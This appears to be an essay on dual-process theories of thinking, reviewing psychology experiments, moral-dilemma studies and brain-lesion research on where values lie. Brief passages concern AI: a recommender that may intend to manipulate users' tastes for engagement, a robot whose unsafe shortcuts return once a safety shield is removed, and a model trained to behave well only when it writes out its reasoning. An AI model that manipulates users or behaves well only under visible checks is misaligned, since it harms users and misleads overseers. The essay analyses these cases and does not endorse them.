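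It isn't hard to find mental processes that mix the features of the two systems. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer mention the accomplished concert pianist, who follows the rules of the music without much awareness of doing so. Her playing is unconscious and fairly effortless, but it is also intended and controllable, because she means to play the piece and can stop when she likes. Someone who lies awake rehearsing an argument with their boss shows the opposite combination. They are conscious of the rehearsing and find it exhausting, but they didn't decide to start and can't easily stop.

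A defender might answer that the features only need to go together most of the time, but inferring the whole bundle from one feature can still often be wrong. Suppose an unconscious process has an 80% chance of being unintended, and the same chance of being uncontrollable and of being effortless, each independent of the others. The chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Someone who infers all three from the process being unconscious would be wrong almost half the time, even though each single inference is fairly safe. If the features were unrelated and each chance were 50%, the inference would be right one time in eight.

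Keren and Schul also objected that speed and effort are matters of degree, so a theory that sorts processes into two types needs a cutoff between them. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer observe that nobody has seriously tried to set one. Keren and Schul's other objection was that if there really are two systems, each should be able to run without the other, and they thought the evidence for this was poor.

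### The same rule, used quickly or slowly

In place of two systems, Kruglanski and Gigerenzer propose that people make every judgment by applying a rule of the form "if these cues, then this judgment", and that the same rule can produce both intuitive and deliberate judgments.

Their best example is catching a ball. When a ball is high in the air, a fielder can fix their gaze on it, start running, and adjust their speed so that the angle of their gaze stays constant. This takes them to where the ball will land, and they don't have to calculate its path. Most fielders do this without thinking, but sailors learn the same rule deliberately, to avoid collisions. If the angle to another boat stays constant, the boats are about to collide, so the sailor changes course.

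Another of Kruglanski and Gigerenzer's examples is closer to a value. Parents often divide their time and attention equally among their children, and Kruglanski and Gigerenzer count this as an intuitive use of the rule "give each an equal share". Investors who spread their money evenly over several funds use the same rule deliberately. If they are right about this, it would be odd to ask whether a person's inclination towards equal shares resides in their intuition or their deliberation.

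The theory then has to explain which rule a person uses. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer think that the task and the person's memory first limit the options. The choice then depends on how much attention and motivation the person has, and on how well each rule seems to suit the situation. Someone who is tired will lean towards rules that are easy to apply, which may be simple rules of thumb or complicated rules that practice has made easy. Simple rules aren't necessarily worse. In studies they cite, picking the tennis player whose name people recognised predicted Wimbledon matches at least as well as the official rankings did.

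Evans and Stanovich reply that this uses the word "rule" so broadly that it covers everything. Any process that a computer can model follows rules in some sense, so we can't infer from the fact that intuition and deliberation both follow rules whether they use the same machinery. This seems right, and it limits what the gaze example can prove, since a fielder and a sailor might follow the same rule by quite different means. Still, the example undermines the idea that you can tell which kind of thinking someone is using from the rule they follow.

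### What a process does, and when it runs

Part of the confusion comes from conflating how a process turns information into a decision with the conditions under which it can do so. Suppose a shop clerk approves a refund in half a second while counting change. We can infer something about the conditions, since the process evidently works quickly and with her attention elsewhere, but we can't infer what the process is. She may be applying the refund policy, copying her colleagues, or getting rid of an annoying customer, and any of these could be called "automatic".

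This is the difference that matters for a question about values. The three clerks will behave differently when the policy changes, the colleagues leave, or the customer is pleasant. We would need to vary those conditions to find out which clerk we have, and timing her more precisely wouldn't help.

The confusion can also make a theory impossible to refute. If "System 1" just means whatever survives distraction, a researcher who finds that people stay honest while distracted will assign their honesty to System 1. If a better experiment finds that distraction does make them less honest, the researcher can move it to System 2. Neither result counts against the theory, because the researcher chooses the label after seeing the result. Sherman and Klein (2023) insist that psychologists must test which features a given process has, and their title sums up their view of the whole theory: *The dual-system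 approach is a useful heuristic but does not accurately describe behavior*.

Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested whether people use a different process when they are told to decide intuitively rather than deliberately. They asked 128 people to make 60 choices between two imaginary stocks, based on predictions from four experts with known track records about whether each stock would do well. In one task, two experts liked both stocks, one who had been right 74 times out of 100 preferred stock A, and one who had been right 68 times preferred stock B. Guessing would be right 50 times, so the expert who preferred A was 24 points better than chance and the one who preferred B was 18 points better. Forst and Glöckner told about half the participants to decide intuitively and as fast as possible, and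 the others to reflect and take their time.

They compared several accounts of how people were choosing. People might add up the weighted predictions step by step, count the favourable ones, or follow the best expert who has a preference. Or all the evidence might act on both options at once, as in a network that settles into the most coherent overall interpretation.

People instructed to deliberate took 9.2 seconds on average instead of 5.6, felt that they were deciding more consciously, and chose the statistically correct answer 91% of the time instead of 87%. But the mix of strategies did not differ detectably between the groups. The network account fitted 59% of participants best. If deliberation meant switching to step-by-step arithmetic, this account should have done worse among the people who deliberated, but it matched 95% of their choices, compared with 91% in the other group. People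 also decided faster when the experts' predictions fitted together, which adding them up one by one would not explain, because the number of predictions was always the same.

This is good evidence that people can think more slowly and more consciously without thinking in a different way, but weaker evidence that this is always the case. All the information was on the screen, so the task required little working memory, and a study of this size could miss a modest shift in strategy. Forst and Glöckner themselves say the results aren't evidence against qualitatively different processes.

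### What the defenders concede, and what they keep

Evans and Stanovich agree with much of the criticism. They accept that the many labels for the two systems have caused confusion and that the features attributed to each system often don't occur together. They also reject several popular beliefs about their theory: that fast thinking must be intuitive, that intuition is to blame for every bias, and that deliberation always gets the right answer.

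They keep the short definition in the first row of the table and treat everything else on the list as a correlate, which the theory predicts only under certain conditions. They say that no psychological theory could meet a standard that requires 62 of 64 combinations to be empty, and that they know of no theorist who has proposed a theory that should meet it.

This reply is strong because its conditions let the theory sometimes predict when the bundled features won't occur together, which a list of features couldn't do. Intuition should do well where there are reliable cues that a person has practised using. It should do badly where there are no such cues, or where someone else has arranged the cues to exploit people, as supermarkets do when they plan their floor space. Cognitive ability should help with the abstract form of Wason's card task, and it does. It should matter much less when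 a realistic story lets people reach the answer by intuition, and in that case the correlation between ability and performance largely disappears.

Evans and Stanovich also argue that intuition and deliberation can differ sharply even though people vary by degrees in how carefully they deliberate and how much they like to think things over. Both regard these variations as differences in style within deliberation.

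Pennycook and colleagues, who include both Evans and Stanovich, go further and say a dual-process theory could rest on a single either-or distinction, without needing any set of features to occur together. They argue that Melnikoff and Bargh attacked assumptions that current theorists have already rejected.

Melnikoff and Bargh replied that a defining feature can't predict anything if it needn't occur with any other feature. They also quoted the defenders' own recent papers, including a 2017 article co-written by Wim De Neys that describes intuitive processing as fast, autonomous and unconscious in a single sentence. Quoting them is fair but less decisive as an argument, because Evans and Stanovich never said the correlations between features were zero, only that they were imperfect.

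The dispute is then about how strong each correlation is, and the critics have the stronger case. Evans and Stanovich cite plenty of evidence that some answers depend on working memory and cognitive ability, along with brain imaging and experiments that hurry or distract people. But none of this establishes that consciousness, intention, control and effort generally rise and fall together, which people assume when they hear a process called "intuitive" and infer the other features.

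Even the short definition combines two properties, running by itself once triggered and needing little working memory. The pianist's playing seems to need little working memory for each movement, but it doesn't start whenever she sees a piano.

A modest distinction remains between thinking that depends heavily on working memory and thinking that doesn't. It helps predict which tasks people will do worse when distracted, but it doesn't describe two parts of the mind. For Evans and Stanovich, the intuitive kind includes inborn modules, some regulation of emotion, unconscious learning, and skills practised until they become automatic. Stanovich renamed it "the autonomous set of systems" because these don't form one system with one set of properties. So the claim that "its values are in the intuitive part" would be vague even about a person.

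### Goals on both sides

Stanovich's own model of the mind has goals at more than one level. The autonomous systems pursue narrow goals unless something stops them. Stopping them takes mental capacity, which is roughly what intelligence tests measure. But the decision to stop them comes from a third level, which Stanovich calls the reflective mind. It contains a person's more general goals, along with habits such as weighing pros and cons before acting.

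The clerk might have a quick urge to get an annoying customer out of the shop and a general aim of treating customers fairly. If both persist across many situations, both are values in the sense of lasting dispositions. On this theory, the interesting facts about her are how strong each is and how reliably the aim interrupts the urge.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) reports the philosopher Markus Schlosser's case against the simplified view that desires come from System 1 and System 2 decides which of them to endorse. Desires can respond to reasoning, since people sometimes stop wanting something when they learn that they can't have it. People can also pursue a goal automatically while still adjusting to the circumstances, so endorsement doesn't always need deliberation. Schlosser also argues that habitual actions can be intentional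 if the person consciously formed a relevant intention at some point, which would fit the pianist.

### What an engineer can stipulate

Psychologists have to infer the two kinds of thinking from behaviour and brain activity, but an engineer who builds an agent with a fast component and a slow one knows that both exist. Ashton and Franklin make this point and warn that psychology gives such a design no extra scientific validity. The distinction is useful only to the extent that it improves the agent's performance.

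They apply the System 2 label to model-based reinforcement learning agents, which plan, and the System 1 label to model-free agents, which don't. Used this way, the labels pass the existence test, since anyone can inspect the program and see whether it plans.

Ashton and Franklin argue that a System 1 agent can have aims, not only reflexes. Their example is a recommender system trained to keep users engaged. If changing users' tastes is a necessary step towards the engagement it achieves, they think the system may intend that change, even though it can't foresee it. To identify such an aim, they look at the reward function, the value function if there is one, and the training environment. They tentatively conclude that a model-free agent can count as intentional only when considered together with the environment it learned in. So they have to look outside the agent to find its aims, even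 when the whole agent is System 1 by definition.

The label also doesn't help when an agent has two components. Ashton and Franklin describe a "shield" that blocks an agent's unsafe actions, often using a model of the world to identify them. They suggest that one could see the shield as a second cognitive system, like System 2. Suppose a warehouse robot earns reward for fast deliveries, and a shield stops it from driving close to people. The robot's hurry then seems to be in System 1 and its caution in System 2.

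Whether that is true depends on when the engineers added the shield. If it was there throughout training, the robot practised only safe routes, and its fast component learned those. Without the shield, the robot will probably still keep its distance from people in familiar aisles, though perhaps not in a new building. If the engineers added the shield after training, removing it will bring back the dangerous shortcuts at once. The two robots have the same components with the same labels, but their disposition to avoid people resides in different places. Someone would have to remove the shield, or know the robot's history, to tell them apart.

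The same goes for calling a language model's written reasoning "System 2". People can define the term that way, but the definition doesn't show that the reasoning has the other features on the list. Even the defining feature, reliance on a limited working memory, is hard to apply to a model. A person deliberates with a small working memory, which is why it's difficult to reason well while remembering a phone number. A transformer can consult all the text in its context whether it answers immediately or reasons first, so anyone who uses the label has to say what in the model corresponds to that limited memory.

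*System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, a post on a rationality forum, discusses Melnikoff and Bargh's objection, and its title suggests a better comparison. If deliberation is intuition plus a place to keep intermediate results, then written reasoning might give a model more room to work without giving it a second set of values. That is close to Seth Herd's view of System 2 as a skilled way of using System 1 repeatedly. Training could still make a model behave well only when it writes out its reasoning.

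## Timed experiments on human reasoning and moral choice

Psychologists test whether the two kinds of thinking lead people to different choices by limiting the time and attention people have for a decision, then comparing their choices with those made without such limits. If a shop clerk would cheat a customer on impulse but deal fairly after a minute's thought, it matters a great deal which kind of thinking holds her values, but it hardly matters if she would do the same thing either way.

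### First and second answers

Many dual-process theories assume that intuition and deliberation produce different answers, and that intuition cannot produce the deliberate one. De Neys (2022), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, calls this assumption exclusivity. The usual illustration is the bat-and-ball puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

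Most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the pair $1.10. According to exclusivity, people who answer "5 cents" first thought of 10 cents and then corrected themselves.

Simply timing people can't test this. Correct answers do tend to take longer, but a slow and correct reasoner may have been working towards 5 cents from the beginning. The two-response method, which Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2011, collects two answers from the same person. In a demanding version, it works like this:

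1. The participant memorises a pattern of dots, which occupies working memory.
2. The problem appears, and the participant has a few seconds to give the first answer that comes to mind.
3. The participant tries to pick the dot pattern out of four. If they choose the wrong one, the researchers discard the trial.
4. The problem appears again, and the participant takes as long as they like over a final answer.

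Exclusivity predicts that people whose final answer is correct first gave a wrong one. If their first answer was already correct, they didn't need the extra time to find it.

*Fast logic?* (Bago and De Neys, 2017) used the method on two other kinds of problem in which a tempting answer conflicts with the correct one. In one, a group contains 995 engineers and 5 boxers, and a person picked at random is strong. The description suggests a boxer, but the numbers make an engineer much more likely. In the other, participants judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises.

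Four experiments set different limits on the first answer. The deadline was based on a separate group, who took almost three seconds when asked only to read the problems and click on something. The percentages below are the share of correct final answers that participants had already given the first time.

| Limit on the first answer | Participants | Engineer-and-boxer problems | Logic problems |
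|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be quick | 101 | 74% | 84% |
| 3-second deadline | 104 | 69% | 88% |
| Dot pattern | 99 | 79% | 86% |
| Deadline and dot pattern | 115 | 76% | 92% |

Tighter limits didn't lower these figures, as they should have if participants had been deliberating before their first answers. There is also evidence that participants weren't simply guessing, though each problem had only two possible answers. On easier versions, where the tempting answer was also correct, they were right both times in 90% of the engineer-and-boxer trials and 73% of the logic trials. Most people also responded consistently across problems, which guessers wouldn't do. The 73% leaves some room for guessing on the logic problems.

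The same data partly support the traditional theory. The most common result was the tempting wrong answer both times. When people did change their answer, they took longer and felt less confident, as expected if they were deliberating. But they changed from wrong to right in only 10% of the engineer-and-boxer trials and 6% of the logic trials. De Neys reports the same pattern for the bat-and-ball problem. He also cites a large study of many such tasks, in which limiting deliberation reduced accuracy from 62% to 52%, a real effect that still left most of the correct answers in place.

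No deadline can guarantee that nobody deliberated. De Neys concedes that exclusivity therefore can't be refuted outright, since a defender can always ask for a shorter deadline. But the early evidence for exclusivity came from the same kinds of limits, so a defender who distrusts them has to distrust that evidence too.

### Greene's theory of moral judgment

The bat-and-ball and roses puzzles have correct answers and little to do with values. Joshua Greene made the best-known attempt to apply dual-process theory to moral values, starting from two dilemmas. In one, a runaway train will kill five workmen unless you pull a lever that diverts it onto a siding, where it will kill one. In the other, you can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the train's path. More people approve of pulling the lever than of pushing the man.

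Greene proposed that the thought of pushing someone to their death sets off a quick emotional reaction against it, and that people need slower reasoning about harms and benefits to overcome that reaction and approve of the push. Greene therefore linked intuition with deontological judgments, which treat some acts as wrong whatever the consequences, and deliberation with utilitarian judgments, which aim at the best overall outcome. In an influential 2001 study, Greene and colleagues found that people took longer to approve of acts like the push than to give other answers. If the original theory were right, concern for the greatest number would be a value that people could express only by deliberating.

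In *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019), Bago and De Neys tested this with the two-response method. Participants answered first under a deadline and a memory load, then again after reflection. In one dilemma, water is rising in a damaged submarine and will kill 12 people on the upper level. You can divert it to the lower level, where it will kill your brother and three others. Most people who chose the sacrifice after reflection had already chosen it in their first answer.

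*Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, a set of lecture notes, also calculates that across the studies, 84% of people's final refusals to sacrifice were already refusals at the first answer. The equivalent figure for final decisions to sacrifice was within half a percentage point. So, relative to how many people ended up with each answer, people switched to refusing after deliberation about as often as they switched to sacrificing. A desire to look consistent doesn't seem to explain the stability, because 85.4% of people chose the sacrifice in a pretest where they answered only once, close to the 84.5% of final answers in the first two-response study.

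A weakness, according to the lecture notes, is that the researchers didn't compare answers across different outcomes, so a quick "yes" might not have depended on the number of lives. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues varied the outcomes in a 2017 study and found that a memory load made people more reluctant to act, whatever the action, but no less sensitive to consequences. This removes some of the older support for Greene, but it is also hard to reconcile with the submarine study. If a load makes people more reluctant to act, the first answers in that study should have included noticeably fewer sacrifices.

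Other experiments have produced mixed results. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Gustav Tinghög and colleagues had 543 people answer dilemmas under time pressure and 559 after a delay. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers 48.6% of the time and the delayed group 45.3%. The difference was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction from Greene's prediction. A memory load had no clear effect either. An earlier study by Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig, however, found that hurried people gave fewer utilitarian answers in the hardest dilemmas. A 2025 paper, *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, still describes the effect of mental load as debated.

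Asking people to reflect can have the opposite effect from what Greene's theory predicts. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, participants who thought about their reasons paid more attention to moral rules. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* that their sensitivity to consequences did not change.

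Some of the confusion may come from the labels. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that researchers can infer how someone reasoned from a yes or no only by making three assumptions:

- people have no third way of deciding, such as asking what a virtuous person would do;
- each kind of reasoning always recommends the same answer;
- nobody makes mistakes in applying it.

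If half the participants pulled the lever, researchers would conclude that half reasoned from consequences, but they would see the same result if everyone had chosen at random. This criticism also applies when Bago and De Neys call a quick choice "utilitarian". It doesn't affect their finding that people rarely change their answer, because that finding doesn't depend on what the answers are called.

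Studies that compare people support Greene's view better than studies that hurry them. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, connect reasoning with utilitarian choices in several ways. De Neys also cites studies in which people who gave utilitarian answers tended to score higher on tests of cognitive ability or thinking style. But such a correlation doesn't show that reflective people work out the answer on the spot. They may have thought about such questions years ago and now find the answer obvious.

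Greene has since accepted that neither kind of judgment is reliably faster. He still holds that separate processes produce them, one more emotional and the other more rational, and relies largely on studies of patients with brain damage as evidence. In this version of the theory, either process could produce a quick choice, so researchers can no longer use timing to tell which one did.

### Is cooperation intuitive?

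In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012), David Rand, Greene and Martin Nowak proposed that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they deliberate. Participants played an anonymous game in groups of four, in which each decided how much money to put into a common pot that the experimenters doubled and divided equally. Someone who put in 40 cents got only 20 cents back from that contribution, so each player did best by giving nothing, although the group did best if everyone gave everything. People who decided quickly gave more, and so did people who were told to hurry.

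In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the key experiment, following a plan they had registered in advance. Across all participants, hurried people gave no more than people who had to wait. But about two-thirds of the hurried group had missed the deadline. When the researchers left out everyone who broke the time limits, as the original analysis had done, the hurried group gave about 10 percentage points more.

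Neither comparison is ideal. Counting everyone is a weak test of hurrying if most people didn't hurry. Leaving out the slow ones undoes the random assignment, because people who can decide within ten seconds may differ from the rest in generosity or in how well they understand the game. The second problem is the more serious, since it can create an effect where there is none. (It matters less for the logic experiments, where participants missed the deadline on 6% to 12% of trials.)

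Later reviews of the literature give the original claim modest support at best. According to De Neys, a 2019 analysis of 91 experiments by Rand found that favouring intuition increased cooperative choices by 3.1% on average. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues analysed 82 experiments in 2020 and also found a positive average effect, but it depended on six experiments that had encouraged people to rely on emotion. Without those six, they detected no effect. Telling people to follow their emotions may also suggest that they ought to be generous.

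Some psychologists have argued the reverse, that people are selfish by impulse and need self-control to share. Both sides assume that one of the two choices requires deliberation. Bago, Bonnefon and De Neys tested that assumption in *Intuition Rather Than Deliberation Determines Selfish and Prosocial Choices* (2021), using seven two-response studies of economic games. People who made the selfish choice after reflection had typically already made it before they had time to think, and the same was true of people who shared.

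### How people know when to think harder

De Neys's second objection to exclusivity doesn't depend on any experiment. A theory with two kinds of thinking has to explain how people sometimes notice that an answer needs checking. A common explanation is that people start to deliberate when deliberation and intuition give different answers. But if only deliberation can produce "5 cents", a person can't detect a conflict with "10 cents" until they have already deliberated.

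The usual fixes have similar problems. If a low-effort kind of deliberation monitored intuition, it would either find the 5-cent answer, which would mean that answer never needed much effort, or miss it and have nothing to compare with 10 cents. A third system that compares the other two would also have to wait for deliberation to finish. If both kinds of thinking ran all the time, people would waste effort on easy problems, and intuition would have to either wait for deliberation or answer without the check. Another option is that people deliberate only when something outside prompts them. De Neys accepts that this is coherent, but it can't explain the people who correct themselves unprompted.

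In his own model, intuition can suggest both answers, and deliberation starts when they are close in strength. The person's uncertainty is

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|,

where I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that "10 cents" has a strength of 0.9, "5 cents" has a strength of 0.3, and deliberation begins when U exceeds 0.7. Then U is 0.4, and the person answers "10 cents" with at most a slight unease. Someone who has practised similar puzzles might have a strength of 0.8 for "5 cents". Their uncertainty is 0.9, so they stop to think. They notice that a 10-cent ball would make the total $1.20, and the strength of that answer drops to 0.2. Uncertainty falls back to 0.4 and they stop deliberating.

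This fits the finding that even people who give the tempting answer are often slower and less confident when it conflicts with the correct one. It also explains how someone can half-notice a mistake and make it anyway. Its explanation of where the intuitions come from is its weakest part. De Neys thinks most of them come from practice, as when a child learns from repeated experience that refusing to share has unpleasant consequences, but he admits there is little direct evidence for this.

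The formula is also provisional. Two weak intuitions of strength 0.1 produce as much uncertainty as two strong ones of strength 0.9, which seems wrong. De Neys suggests multiplying U by both strengths, which gives 0.01 for the weak pair and 0.81 for the strong pair. But on a completely new problem, where both strengths are zero, the revised formula gives zero uncertainty. The person would then never start to deliberate when deliberation is most needed, so the model needs a different correction.

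### Objections to dropping exclusivity

The best counterexamples come from research on mindreading, the skill of working out what other people believe. In a typical experiment, a three-year-old sees a character who doesn't know that an object has moved. When asked where the character will search, the child names the wrong place but looks at the right one. Low and Watts reported in 2013 that adults also looked at the right place in a task like this. When the character's mistake was about identity, such as taking one object for two, both children and adults looked at the wrong place, although spoken answers still improved with age. The fast process behind the eye movements seems unable to reach an answer that adults can reach by thinking.

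A related experiment poses a problem for De Neys's model. Young children bet on which of two slides a character would come down. They looked towards the correct slide but confidently bet everything on the other. If placing a bet involves deliberation, something other than uncertainty must have started that deliberation.

These results make it implausible that intuition can reach every answer that deliberation can. They support the theories of moral choice and cooperation less strongly, because those theories assume that intuition cannot make ordinary choices, such as keeping some money or preferring to save five lives rather than one.

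Dewey, in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, defends the weaker assumption that intuition might generate both "10 cents" and "5 cents" while deliberation is more likely to select the second. Dewey recommends that psychologists replace "only" with "more likely" and check the claim for each kind of judgment, because they can't compare intuition with deliberation unless they can tell which responses come from which. This is sensible and fits the small effects in the experiments. But the claim that deliberation makes fair choices somewhat more likely is much weaker than the claim that fairness resides in deliberation.

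People's quick logical answers may also have nothing to do with logic. Omid Ghasemi and colleagues argued this in 2022, and De Neys takes the possibility seriously. People may be responding to surface features that usually accompany a valid argument. They also often struggle to justify a correct first answer, and do better after they have had time to think. The same could be true of moral choices. For example, a clerk who is quick to treat customers fairly might only be responding to a friendly face.

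### Does deliberation reveal someone's real values?

In these experiments, people usually gave the same answer to a moral dilemma after reflection as they had given in a hurry. If, as seems natural, what people really value is what they would choose on reflection, then their hurried answers usually matched their values.

Reflection can still help people explain a choice and expose it to criticism. But De Neys points out that people also deliberate to find arguments for what they already favour intuitively, so a good justification is weak evidence that reasoning produced the choice.

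The minority who change their minds are harder to interpret. Suppose someone refuses the sacrifice under time pressure and accepts it after a minute's thought. Giving the second answer more authority because they are more willing to stand by it is a judgment about which answer ought to count, and timing the answers can't settle that. One pair of answers also doesn't show a disposition that holds across many situations. To show that, researchers would have to give the same person many dilemmas with different numbers and different victims, both with and without time to think.

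A value can also come from deliberation and later operate without it. If the clerk once worked out carefully why she shouldn't cheat customers, and has followed that conclusion for years, she may now be honest without thinking about it. Her honesty would count as intuitive in a timed experiment, even though she reasoned her way to it.

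## What brain recordings and lesions show about where values lie

Writers who locate an AI's motives in one component often assume that human motives come from one brain region. The most familiar version of this idea is the "lizard brain", an ancient core that supposedly produces our urges while the newer tissue around it does the thinking.

### The three-layer brain

The neuroscientist Paul MacLean divided the human brain into three "complexes", which he thought evolution had added one after another. The reptilian complex included the basal ganglia, the limbic system dealt with emotion, and the neomammalian complex handled abstract planning, tool-making, language and self-awareness. According to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*, MacLean believed these remained semi-independent brains, each with its own intelligence, memory and sense of time. McGill Office for Science and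 Society's *You Do Not Have a Lizard Brain* partly blames Carl Sagan for the idea's popularity.

Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, point out that neurobiologists rejected MacLean's account of brain evolution long ago, although introductory psychology textbooks still repeat it. If that account were right, it would make sense to ask which of the three brains holds a person's values. The earliest jawed fish already had basal ganglia, so they can't have first evolved in reptiles. According to the ethologist Enrique Font, in *Reptiles*, reptile brains have the same major subdivisions as those of other vertebrates, so they aren't missing the layers MacLean thought evolved later.

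So we can't call a motive primitive just because the region it comes from is supposedly old. Regions of the same age can still have very different jobs, and we have to study recordings and lesions (areas of damage) to find out what those jobs are.

### Inferring a process from a brain scan

Researchers scanned the brains of rats as they suckled their pups and as they received cocaine. Suckling produced more activity in the striatum, which many studies have linked to reward, so the researchers concluded that suckling is more rewarding than cocaine.

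Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, calls this kind of reasoning "reverse inference". An ordinary inference from imaging starts with a known mental process and finds out which region becomes active. A reverse inference starts with the active region and concludes that the process is under way. It is only as good as the region is selective, and Bayes' theorem shows how much difference that makes:

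P(process | activity) = P(activity | process) × P(process) / P(activity).

Poldrack applied the theorem to Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in a cube 20 millimetres wide.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Region active | 166 | 199 |
| Region not active | 703 | 2,154 |

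The region was active in 19% of the language comparisons (166 of 869) and 8.5% of the others (199 of 2,353). Suppose you thought there was a 50% chance that a task involved language, and then saw activity in this region. The new probability is

(0.191 × 0.5) / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69.

That's an improvement on 50%, but it still leaves almost a one-in-three chance that the task doesn't involve language. If you had started at 20%, you would only reach 36%. If a region were active in 19% of both kinds of comparison, seeing it active wouldn't change your estimate.

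The activity multiplies the odds by 2.3, which statisticians conventionally count as weak evidence. The factor rose to 4.5 when Poldrack used a cube 4 millimetres wide and fell to 1.7 when he used one 40 millimetres wide. Many of the regions people name in reverse inferences are large. The database also sorted experiments into broad categories such as "language" and "reasoning", so we can learn little from these numbers about finer processes, let alone a particular value such as fairness.

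### Greene's scans

Joshua Greene's theory links refusals to harm someone with emotion, and approvals of harm for the greater good with reasoning. It began with a 2001 study in which he and his colleagues scanned people's brains as they considered "personal" dilemmas, like pushing a man off a footbridge, and "impersonal" ones, like pulling a lever. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, posterior cingulate and angular gyrus, which neuroscientists then associated with emotion. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes that they associated with working memory.

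Quinlan and Cohen point out that the 2001 scans, which look like a map of dual-process theory, compare dilemmas rather than answers. The scans didn't show that people who approved of the push used different regions from people who refused. Greene's group looked for such a difference in a 2004 follow-up. When people approved of a harmful act in a difficult personal dilemma, they had more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an upper, outer part of the frontal lobe that Greene associates with abstract reasoning and control. That supports the theory, but activity in a region associated with emotion also predicted approval. Greene's group conceded that it would be too simple to match one kind of judgment with cognition and the other with emotion.

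Inferring emotion from activity in the regions labeled "emotional" in 2001 is also a reverse inference. Those regions largely belong to what neuroscientists now call the default mode network, which is often more active when people rest or let their minds wander than when they work on a task. Quinlan and Cohen cite more recent evidence that its activity varies with how much detail people are holding in mind, not how emotional the experience is. Imagining pushing a large man off a bridge may activate these regions more than imagining pulling a lever simply because it involves more detail.

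Poldrack used Greene's study to show how a reverse inference can be strengthened, because people's slowness to approve of personal harms seemed to support the same conclusion as the scans. Greene's later concession about speed removes much of that extra support.

### Moral choices after brain damage

Lesions are better evidence than scans because they can show that a region affects a choice. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobe. The patients were more willing than other people to kill one person with their own hands to save several.

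The change was quite specific. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of lesion studies, reports that these patients usually give normal answers to other moral questions, such as whether to commit tax fraud. In the extreme dilemmas, they decide faster than other people, and their skin conductance, a measure of emotional arousal, rises less.

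Greene attributes this to the damage removing the emotional reaction against killing while leaving the reasoning intact. Critics replied that he had previously assigned some of the reasoning to the damaged area, so his theory should have predicted fewer approvals. His explanation fits the skin-conductance results well, even if he arrived at it afterwards.

The idea that ventromedial damage removes emotional reactions and leaves only cool calculation fits other results from similar patients less well. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Patients who relied only on calculation should accept almost any offer, since a little money is better than none. *The role of social cognition in decision making* reports that these patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did. The review of lesion studies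 adds that patients with ventromedial damage tend to judge actions by their outcomes and overlook intentions, so they may be lenient towards someone who tried and failed to poison a friend. Each of these changes could be explained separately, but together they don't look like the loss of a single value or of emotion in general.

Damage to the hippocampus, which helps people remember events and imagine scenes, has the opposite effect on the dilemmas. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) tested five men whose hippocampus had shrunk on both sides after an illness. The patients had normal scores for language, mood and reasoning, and their amygdalas were no smaller than those of eleven healthy men of similar age and ability.

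All the men considered 50 scenarios, including 13 in which killing someone would save a greater number of people. In one, they imagined commanding a submarine trapped under ice, without enough oxygen for everyone to reach the surface, and had to decide whether to shoot a fatally injured crewman to save the others. The patients approved of such killings significantly less often than the healthy men. They also showed more emotional arousal and said afterwards that they had relied on emotional instinct.

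McCormick and colleagues explain the effect of hippocampal damage as trouble picturing consequences. This is more plausible than the idea that the damage removed a concern for the greater number stored in the hippocampus. The healthy men described combining their horror at the act with a mental picture of its consequences and a reconsideration of the benefits. Someone who struggles to picture the rest of the crew surviving has less to weigh against the horror. So a person's choices could change a great deal while their concern for other people's lives stayed the same. Seth Herd's idea of values as a critic's evaluations had a similar problem, because the critic can only score the consequences that come to mind.

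These studies asked small groups of patients about imaginary dilemmas, and nobody knows what the patients would do in real ones. But the lesions show that the two regions contribute differently to moral choice, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the brain is an undifferentiated whole.

### Looking for the Donkey Kong transistor

Opposite effects from two lesions do not prove that each region is dedicated to one kind of judgment. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this sort of inference from lesions on the processor of an early Atari games console, which engineers understand completely. Using a simulation accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, they disabled the processor's 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

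Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The few hundred that remained included some that only one of the games needed. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might conclude that these were "Donkey Kong transistors" and "Space Invaders transistors".

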